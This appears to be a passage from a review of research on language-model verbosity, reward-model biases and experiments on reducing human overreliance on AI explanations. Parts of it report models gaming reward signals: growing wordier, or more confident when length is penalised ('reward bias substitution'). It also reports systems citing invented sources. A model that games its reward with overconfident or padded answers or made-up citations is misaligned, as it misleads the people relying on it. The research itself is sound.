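Suppose a question has a short answer and a long answer that are equally good, and raters choose the long one 52.5% of the time. The reward model can reproduce these choices by scoring the long answer 0.1 higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of the third step, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour.

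If the language model originally gave each answer half the time and β is 0.05, the long answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the short one, so the model will give it 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the ideal, but they illustrate how even a mild preference for long answers among raters can produce a wordy model.

Raters may also have good reasons for preferring longer answers, which often contain more information. But the reward model is trained only on which answer they chose, not on their reasons. If the better answers also tend to be longer, a score based partly on length can fit the choices as well as one based on quality alone, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not solve this.

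*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early evidence. Shen and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary reward models could learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't make them more helpful. Saito and colleagues (2023) found a similar preference in GPT-4 when it replaced human raters. Chiang and Lee (2024) used questions whose answers were already in the text, and found that models trained on preferences still produced long, unnecessary calculations, which often introduced mistakes. Automated judges preferred long answers even when only the short one was correct.

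In a more favourable account, Hu and colleagues (2024) argued that longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges, separating added information from filler. When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually preferred it, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. When the extra text was filler, most still favoured length overall, but Claude Sonnet 4 tended to prefer concise answers. A judge that rewards both information and filler will push a model toward longer answers, whether or not the added text is informative.

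Answers can also get longer without any preference for length. *CAPE* (2025) describes a problem that Liu and colleagues (2025) found in GRPO, a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the answer's length. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, the penalty per word-piece is 0.01 in an answer of 100 pieces and 0.001 in an answer of 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short wrong ones, which could make a model's wrong answers longer than its correct ones.

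### Attempts to correct it

Dubois and colleagues (2024) proposed an early correction for length in automated comparisons between models. They estimated how much of a model's win rate came from the length of its answers and removed that part. The resulting rankings agreed better with those from a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The correction makes the comparison fairer but does not shorten the models' answers.

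Others have tried to correct the reward models, and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of about the same length (171 words), and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A model that rewards only correctness should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy.

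All five reward models failed this test, but not all in the same way. An older model did no better than chance when the two answers were about equally long, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models had been trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, and they were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was wordy. So it is no longer safe to assume that a reward model favours long answers.

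A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. To correct the scores, Fein and colleagues averaged the points for wordy answers and the points for concise ones, then removed the direction between the two averages from every answer before scoring it. This reduced the effect of length on the scores without making the reward models less accurate on concise answers.

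The same reward models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Training with such scores would discourage the wording that helped people spot doubtful answers in the quiz experiment.

#### When a length penalty changes something else

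A simpler correction is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by subtracting a fixed amount from its score for every 100 word-pieces. They trained it four times with no penalty and four times with each of two penalty sizes.

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer trivia questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty seems to have caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, meaning that when training stops rewarding one superficial feature, the model can still raise its score by developing another.

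Shortening explanations may therefore not reduce overreliance. People in the quiz experiment responded strongly to stated confidence, so a shorter but more confident answer might be just as persuasive when it is wrong. The reward-model experiment, however, used one small model and one reward model and had no human readers, so it shows only that answers can become more confident as they get shorter.

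Developers can easily miss that a correction has replaced a bias towards length with another bias, because they often check it on a fixed collection of answers. The reward model may no longer favour length in that collection, but further training produces new answers, which may differ in confidence or flattery instead. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another problem. They recommend measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the answers a model gives after training.

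The tendency toward longer answers is widespread but not inevitable. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes answers growing longer over successive rounds of training, including with methods that have no separate reward model. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) reports a training method that improved answers without making them longer. The method scores an answer by how well another program can reconstruct the original request from it. Extra text raises the score only if it is on topic, but a model could still add relevant detail that nobody needs.

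### How much text models add to simple answers

To measure how wordy models are in practice, Borisov and colleagues built YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts that need only a short answer. The prompts include 60 vague or meaningless inputs, such as "help" or "42", 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it adds to that:

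excess = max(0, length of the model's answer − length of the minimal answer)

For example, a model asked for the freezing point of water in Celsius might add the temperature in Fahrenheit and a note on impurities and pressure. That answer is 147 characters long and the minimal one is a single character, so the excess is 146. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median excesses for the three kinds of prompt. The score excludes any hidden reasoning that the model produces before its answer.

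Across 76 entries, some of which are the same model with its reasoning mode on or off, the YapIndex ranged from 22.7 to 1,427.

| Model | Vague input | Factual question | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
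| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Newer models were not consistently wordier, although the briefest model was one of the oldest. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and YapIndex was only 0.21. Release date therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in YapIndex, and the correlation could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.12).

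A model's overall score is also a poor guide to how it answers any one kind of request. GPT-5 typically added fewer than nine characters to a factual answer but more than 270 to its reply to a vague input, and Grok 4.1 Fast did the reverse. Turning on a reasoning mode barely changed most models' scores, but it tripled Qwen-Plus's and halved DeepSeek-V3.2's. This suggests that length depends on training choices and settings rather than on capability.

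YapBench does not show that models' explanations of medical advice are too long. Its prompts have obvious short answers, whereas a doctor considering an unfamiliar diagnosis may need a paragraph. The researchers also sent the prompts without the standing instructions that a company can use to set the length of its product's answers. The benchmark cannot link length to accuracy either, because the researchers expected almost any model to get these questions right and did not check the answers.

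### What developers ask for

An early version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. This default combines completeness with economy, but a model must still balance them in each answer, and raters' preferences can affect that balance.

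Such documents can influence length because developers use them in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) plays a crucial role in training Anthropic's Claude models, according to its preface. But a written rule does not guarantee the behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI's own measurements, published on its alignment blog, put overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover all kinds of behaviour, so a model could score well and still write too much.

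### Are longer answers more often right?

Readers would be right to trust longer answers more if those answers were usually more accurate. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, tested whether they were, using 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. They gave each question to 34 language models twice, once on its own and once with a report of relevant evidence from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site. Every model received the same report for a given question.

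| What the models received | Average accuracy | Median length, right answers | Median length, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74% | 280 word-pieces | 256 word-pieces |
| Question and evidence report | 81% | 660 | 668 |

With the question only, right answers were slightly longer than wrong ones (*p* = 0.020). Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random right answer is longer than a random wrong one minus the chance that it is shorter, was 0.04. Someone who always picked the longer of a right and a wrong answer would therefore be correct about 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With the evidence report, this difference disappeared.

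A long answer should therefore have made a reader barely more confident. The models are right 74% of the time. If 52% of their right answers and 48% of their wrong ones counted as long, a long answer would have about a 75.5% chance of being right.

However, answers written with the evidence report were more than twice as long as those written without it, and their accuracy was seven points higher. If the two sets were combined, longer answers would be right more often, even though length was almost useless for predicting accuracy within each set. Answers were probably longer and more accurate with the report because it gave models both more to write about and better information.

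#### Longer answers in legal research

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, found a much stronger link by comparing whole models. They gave 413 questions about American law to 13 models that could search the web and case law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions and an average of 9.4 criteria for each answer. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion and its citations passed a check.

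Models whose answers were longer on average tended to get more questions right. The Spearman correlation, which compares the models' ranking by length with their ranking by accuracy, was about 0.7. With only 13 models, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9, so the link is probably real but its strength is uncertain.

Drozdov and colleagues think this is because more capable models happen to write more. GPT-5.5 came second, with 40.0% of answers correct, although its answers averaged only about 990 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third, with 38.5% correct and an average of about 2,320 words. The attorneys' own reference answers averaged 536 words. In the public sample, most of the models' extra text was headings, background and detailed discussion of undisputed points.

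The grading may also favour length directly. If an answer must meet nine criteria and has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it meets all nine only 39% of the time. If more coverage raises each chance to 95%, the figure rises to 63%. Extra paragraphs are penalised only if they contain a bad citation. This is a reasonable way to grade legal research, because an answer that omits a necessary exception is wrong in practice. But in diagnosis, naming the wrong disease is a mistake however much the explanation covers.

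#### Why one model can show the opposite pattern

A correlation across models does not tell a reader whether to trust the longer answers from one model. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions:

| Model | Right answers | Average length when right | Wrong answers | Average length when wrong | Average length overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40 | 200 words | 60 | 300 words | 260 words |
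| Stronger | 80 | 500 words | 20 | 600 words | 520 words |

The stronger model writes twice as much as the weaker one and is right twice as often. Within each model, though, wrong answers are 100 words longer than right ones. The wordier model is therefore the better choice for a hospital, but a doctor using either model should be more suspicious of its longer answers.

Pooling all 200 answers hides this. The average right answer is then (40 × 200 + 80 × 500) / 120 = 400 words, and the average wrong answer is (60 × 300 + 20 × 600) / 80 = 375. Right answers look slightly longer because most of them come from the wordier model. Farajiamiri and colleagues also pooled their 34 models, so their result does not rule out a stronger link, in either direction, within a single model.

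Some evidence suggests that longer answers are less accurate. Borisov and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. GPT-4 did so in about half of its answers on some tasks. The wordy answers were often less accurate, and they tended to occur when other measures showed the model was uncertain. Harder questions may explain part of this, since they could cause both longer answers and more mistakes. But if the pattern holds for current models, readers who become more confident when an answer is longer should often become less confident instead.

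Readers may have learned to trust longer explanations from their experience with other people. A colleague who writes a detailed explanation has spent time on the case, so the length is at least weak evidence of care. A language model can produce an equally long explanation in seconds, whether or not its conclusion is sound. A hospital could check whether length signals accuracy in its own system by comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers to questions of similar difficulty.

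## Tested ways to limit overreliance on detailed explanations

Shortening explanations to reduce overreliance can backfire. In the 2015 study, clinicians who saw the short list rejected more correct diagnoses. Separately, a small language model became more confident when training penalised long answers. Most of the remedies researchers have tested instead make the system's mistakes easier to find, put evidence next to the explanation, or get people to think before they accept an answer.

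A remedy can also lower the overreliance rate, *o*, by making people distrust all of the AI's advice. It improves judgement only if it reduces *o* by more than it raises the underreliance rate, *u*, so that 1 − *u* − *o* goes up.

### Making advice cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people check some advice and not other advice because they weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A person can solve the problem herself, verify the system's answer using its explanation, or accept the answer unchecked, which takes no effort. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if verifying the answer with it is much easier than solving the problem unaided.

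A simplified formula, which is not from the paper, shows the logic. Let *q* be the probability that the advice is wrong and *V* the value of a right answer to the person, and assume that checking always reveals the right answer. Checking then gains *q* × *V* on average, so it is worthwhile when:

q × V > the lower of (effort of solving the problem alone, effort of checking the explanation)

Suppose a system is wrong 20% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking its answer then earns a person an extra 10 cents on average. The effort figures in the table are invented and also in cents.

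| Task | Solving it alone | Checking the explanation | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 2 | Checks | Checks |
| Hard, explanation easy to follow | 15 | 5 | Accepts unchecked | Checks |
| Hard, explanation difficult to follow | 15 | 14 | Accepts unchecked | Accepts unchecked |

The explanation matters only in the middle row. The formula also implies that people check less as a system improves. If the system were wrong only 5% of the time, checking would gain 2.5 cents, and even the easy explanation of a hard task would not be worth reading. The overreliance rate could then rise, even though the system would make fewer wrong suggestions.

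Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. Reading an AI system's argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage, and adding up its calorie estimates for each ingredient of a meal is about as hard as estimating the calories in the whole meal.

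#### The maze experiments

They tested the account with 731 people and a set of mazes, which were easy (10 squares by 10), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

Some people saw only the exit the system suggested. Others also saw its path through the maze, either drawn on the maze or written in words, such as "left, up, right". When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

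| Comparison | Maze | Difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation against drawn path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation against drawn path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation against drawn path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written path against drawn path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written path against drawn path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
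| Bonus of 1 cent against 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

A positive number means that people accepted more wrong suggestions in the first condition named. The differences appear to be in log-odds. If so, 1.74 means that the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze were about 5.7 times as high without the drawn path.

The results mostly match the predictions. Drawn paths clearly reduced overreliance only in hard mazes, and people relied less on wrong suggestions when a right answer paid more. But the intervals for medium and hard mazes overlap a lot, so it is less certain that drawn paths help more in hard mazes than in medium ones.

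The written path described every step, as the drawn path did, but it did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. A complete explanation was of little use when people had to trace a long list of directions through a maze.

The written path did not increase overreliance either, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting. However, the researchers had tried to keep trust from affecting the results by stressing that people could reject suggestions and by letting them practise with a system that made mistakes and told them when it had. A list of directions is also less persuasive than a paragraph of medical reasoning.

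Another 76 people chose between mazes that paid 100 credits and came with only a suggestion, and mazes that paid less but came with an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for drawn paths than for written ones, and about 17 more for drawn paths in medium mazes than in easy ones. People therefore valued the explanations that made checking easier. But the doctors in the X-ray experiment preferred the prose explanations, which led them to accept more wrong advice. They may have preferred prose because they could not tell as easily which explanations were helping.

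#### When an explanation works like a proof

In one small test, the system coloured its path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this accepted none of the wrong suggestions, but they judged only about 45 in total, so the true acceptance rate could still be several per cent. A bigger problem is that a system able to detect its own mistake in this way could look for another exit instead of relying on a person to notice.

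Ordinary drawn paths avoid that problem, but they have an advantage that most explanations lack. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the suggestion is right, and anyone can see whether it does. The reasons for a diagnosis rarely prove that it is right, so the doctor could confirm every fact on the list for the 22-year-old student without learning whether the student had a tumour.

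One of the 2015 clinicians wanted the screen to show that this tumour usually causes ringing in only one ear. The doctor could then have checked the diagnosis more easily, by asking the student which ear was ringing. A sentence like this is much shorter than the list of symptoms and test results, and it gives the doctor a way to find evidence against the suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test anything like this, and they caution that their results may not extend to medicine or to explanations that only roughly describe a system's reasoning.

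The maze experiments measured overreliance but not how often people rejected correct advice. People made more correct decisions overall in hard mazes when they saw the drawn path, so any increase in rejected correct advice was too small to cancel the benefit.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

A partial explanation gives people some of the reasoning behind an AI's suggestion and leaves them to work out the rest. This is meant to make them think harder about the suggestion than they would if they could read why it is right.

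*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on overreliance in which everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network in which each link had a stated length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewer still with a full explanation. This is the opposite of the pattern in the 2015 study of clinicians.

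The effort needed to check an explanation may account for the difference. In an invented example, a system suggests a route from A to D through B and explains that the two links are 4 and 5 miles long. The user can add these up to get 9 miles, notice a direct road of 7 miles, and reject the suggestion. If the explanation left out one length, she would have to look it up, which might make her think but would also make the mistake harder to find.

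The paper suggests that partial explanations could be valuable in fields such as medical diagnosis, but its results better support full explanations, at least where people can check them. A partial explanation might still be better where a full one would only be persuasive, but shortest routes and spelling mistakes are poor tests of that because people can check both themselves. The main finding also concerns wrong suggestions, and people who think harder may reject more right ones too, so lower overreliance does not by itself show that they judged better.

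### Sources and visible contradictions

Another way to help people check an answer is to link to its sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants looked for sources to verify the details and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself.

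The researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. They had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, a search engine based on language models. Each response gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Participants saw different combinations of these features, so the researchers could separate the effect of explanations from the effect of sources.

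| Added to the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |

Adding explanations led people to rely more on the AI's answers whether they were right or wrong, while adding sources led them to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Both made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

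It is less clear that sources worked because people read them. In a question-answering task of this kind, participants opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026, *Show me the evidence*). Warren and colleagues suggest that people may have responded more to the credibility of the linked sites than to their content. The experimenters had vetted the sources for quality.

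Sources given by real systems can be unreliable. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which search engines based on language models often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that their sources did not support. They cite another in which ChatGPT invented sources on medical topics. If people rarely open the links, a fake source could make a wrong answer more convincing.

Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced reliance on wrong answers, compared with both consistent explanations and no explanation. For example, the AI might deny that Paris has hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo, then list more Games for Paris. This resembles the X-ray experiment, in which the many errors in the explanations helped doctors notice that the suggestion was wrong.

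A program could highlight contradictions in a language model's responses. Kim and colleagues recommend trying this and testing it with users before putting it into a product. The effect of the contradictions themselves is uncertain because the study used naturally occurring ones instead of adding them to responses at random. Responses with contradictions may have differed in other ways, such as how hard the question was. Right answers can also come with contradictory explanations, so highlighting could lead people to reject good advice.

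### Showing the evidence itself

If people seldom follow links, a system can display the evidence on the same screen. Warren and colleagues did this in a fact-checking experiment with 208 online workers. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open with a click. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

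The system's explanations took one of three forms:

- A *verdict explanation* gave the reasons for the verdict, based on the documents.
- An *uncertainty explanation* described where the documents agreed or conflicted, and how this affected the system's certainty.
- A control text merely repeated the verdict and the percentage.

Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the verdict was right or wrong and regardless of which text they saw. They used the evidence less often when they had a real explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed weak or flawed.

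In an early trial of the experiment, participants had unlimited time and only had to decide whether a claim was true. They often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI system. The researchers had to change the question and add a five-minute limit to get people to consider its advice. People who have the time and ability to read the evidence may not need the explanation.

This does not establish that displaying evidence reduces overreliance, because every participant could open the documents, which left no group for comparison. Better support comes from the experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which people who read passages from an article accepted far fewer wrong answers than people who read an AI explanation. But the passages replaced the explanation, and people who read them also rejected more right answers.

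Displaying explanations and evidence together may give less help to the people who most need it. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. If that pattern holds elsewhere, people who are already sceptical will do most of the checking.

### Letting people step through the reasoning

People may also miss mistakes because a long explanation is hard to follow. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed people the same reasoning in different formats. One of their school mathematics problems asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The solution converts each side to feet and multiplies 5 by 10 to get 50 square feet.

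The researchers showed solutions like this as plain text, as text that appeared one step at a time, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram with numbers in boxes and arrows between them. The three interactive displays also had a summary of the problem, buttons to move through the steps, and a consistent colour for each quantity. The 125 students each used one display to review ten solutions. They judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, said which step was wrong.

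| Display | Correct judgements | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Step-by-step text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays beat plain text on correct judgements, with *p*-values of 0.047, 0.023 and 0.003 in the order of the table. The differences in time could be due to chance. (The paper gives an identical overall test result for accuracy, wrong steps and time, which is probably a mistake for at least two of them.)

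The accuracy figures need care because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average for any display. Accuracy here depends almost entirely on overreliance:

accuracy = 0.9 × (1 − o) + 0.1 × (1 − u)

Each student had only one right solution, so *u* is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 100%. Overreliance was therefore between 18% and 29% with plain text and between 5% and 16% with the diagram. These ranges do not overlap, so the diagram reduced overreliance whatever the value of *u*. The ranges for the other two displays overlap with the range for plain text.

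Students with the diagram were also much better at finding the wrong step, so they were not just more suspicious. It is uncertain how many good solutions they would have rejected in a more balanced set. The researchers did not use a balanced design because it would have needed 18 solutions per person, which they thought would tire participants.

The result shows that people can catch more mistakes even with more on the screen, since the interactive displays added a summary and colours to the same reasoning. It is unclear which addition helped. The students were also looking for errors from the start, in problems they could easily solve, whereas a doctor reading a diagnosis has other things to do and may not know the answer.

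### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

Most remedies give everyone the same explanation. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead varied the explanation according to how much the person trusted the system at that moment. The system gave reasons for its answer when trust was low, and reasons its answer might be wrong (a *counter-explanation*) when trust was high.

This approach deliberately uses the persuasive effect of explanations to push people who reject advice too readily toward accepting it, and people who accept advice too readily toward rejecting it.

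Participants worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the system's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust from 0 to 10. Lay people answered science questions with two options, and medical doctors chose among four diagnoses for computer-generated patients.

Doctors' mistakes were closely related to how much they trusted the system. When their first answer differed from the system's, they switched to a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected a right diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

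Timing explanations according to users' trust reduced both kinds of mistake. It cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. These are the best results from several settings, so a typical benefit would be smaller.

The gain in accuracy is hard to explain by persuasion alone. Doctors were right 74% of the time without the system, which was itself right 71% of the time. Lay people were right 67% of the time alone, and the two systems they used were right 71% and 64% of the time. With accuracies this close, a general push toward or away from the systems' advice could not have helped much, so the explanations probably helped people see when to switch.

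Hospitals would find this remedy hard to copy. In the study, doctors learned the right diagnosis after every case, which kept their trust in line with the system's track record. Real balance disorders take several visits on average to diagnose correctly. The doctors also had to report their trust each time, because the researchers could not estimate it accurately enough from behaviour.

Low trust can be justified, too. If a system is much less accurate than the doctor, she is right to ignore it most of the time, and explanations supporting its recommendations would push her toward bad advice. A hospital would need to know how accurate both are before deciding that her trust is too low.

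### Requiring a first judgement or a pause

The remaining remedy leaves the explanation unchanged. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. For example, a system can ask for the user's own answer first or delay its explanation.

Forcing is based on the theory that people mostly think quickly and automatically, and only sometimes slowly and analytically. Someone thinking quickly may notice that there is an explanation without examining it. Forcing could also work under the cost-benefit account, because a person who has to wait anyway saves less time by accepting the answer unchecked.

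The experiment, with 199 participants, compared three forcing designs with two ordinary explanation designs and with no AI. Forcing reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary explanations. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out in a separate paper that it also reduced reliance on correct advice. People seem to have become more sceptical in general. By the break-even formula, such general scepticism is worthwhile mainly where accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting correct advice.

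*To Trust or to Think* reports that participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Staff preferences would therefore be a poor guide for choosing among these designs too.

#### Do later experiments agree?

Later results conflict, and making a first judgement before seeing the AI's advice is evidently not enough to prevent overreliance. In the student-support experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who had to answer first accepted more wrong advice than people who saw the advice immediately. In the experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, everyone answered first, yet doctors with high trust still adopted a quarter of the AI's wrong diagnoses that differed from their own.

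Pauses have a somewhat better record. Srinivasan and Thomason inserted pauses based on users' trust and found that this reduced overreliance but did not make people less likely to reject correct advice. This makes sense because a pause gives a doubtful person more time but no reason to believe the system.

Another gap is the long-term effect of cognitive forcing. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested it as a short intervention within a single session. An hour-long experiment can't show whether a doctor who has to type an answer before every suggestion would learn to think first or to type anything to get past the screen.

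#### Who benefits

Forcing may help some people more than others. Psychologists call a person's tendency to enjoy and seek out difficult thinking *need for cognition*, and they measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." People with a high need for cognition benefited more from forcing in the 2021 experiment and more from explanations in the experiment on partial explanations.

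This pattern is awkward for a remedy meant to help people who would not otherwise think carefully, but it is not universal. Need for cognition made no clear difference to how much drawn paths helped people in hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that even people who like thinking were inclined to accept the AI's answer in those mazes. Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations of individual predictions improved reliance among people with a low need for cognition. A simple explanation of the individual case may suit them better than an extra task.

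### Which remedies improve judgement

The experiments differ too much in task and system to rank the remedies by size of effect. Those that report whether people followed wrong advice, or give enough data to infer it, still allow a rough comparison of whether each remedy reduced or increased overreliance.

| Remedy | Acceptance of wrong advice | Rejection of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn path in a hard maze | Fell | Not measured separately, but accuracy rose |
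| Sources | Fell | Fell |
| Reasoning as a diagram | Fell | Barely tested |
| Explanations timed to trust | Fell | Fell |
| Pauses timed to trust | Fell | No improvement |
| Cognitive forcing (2021) | Fell | Rose |

Sources and explanations timed to users' trust have the clearest evidence of helping people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, since people became less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject correct advice. Drawn paths and the diagram probably helped too, because they made a specific error visible, and people who can see what is wrong have less reason to reject everything. Cognitive forcing seems instead to have made people more sceptical of advice in general.

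The remedies that seem to improve judgement all gave people new information for judging whether the advice was right, such as a source or a reason against it. Cognitive forcing only gives people more time or a reason to think, which does little to help someone who doesn't know enough to spot the mistake. Wording that matches a model's real confidence may also help, but the quiz experiment tested this only in a simulation.

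Very few of these tests have included clinicians. The exception here is *Adjust for Trust*, which had 20 doctors in each condition, computer-generated patients and a simulated system. Some results from the earlier clinical experiments are also relevant, such as the X-ray study in which doctors accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a heat map accompanied the prose. The mazes, mathematics problems and spelling corrections all had answers that an ordinary person could check on the spot. A general practitioner reading about a rare inner ear disorder often cannot do that, and she may have to refer the patient, order a scan or wait before she learns whether the system was right.
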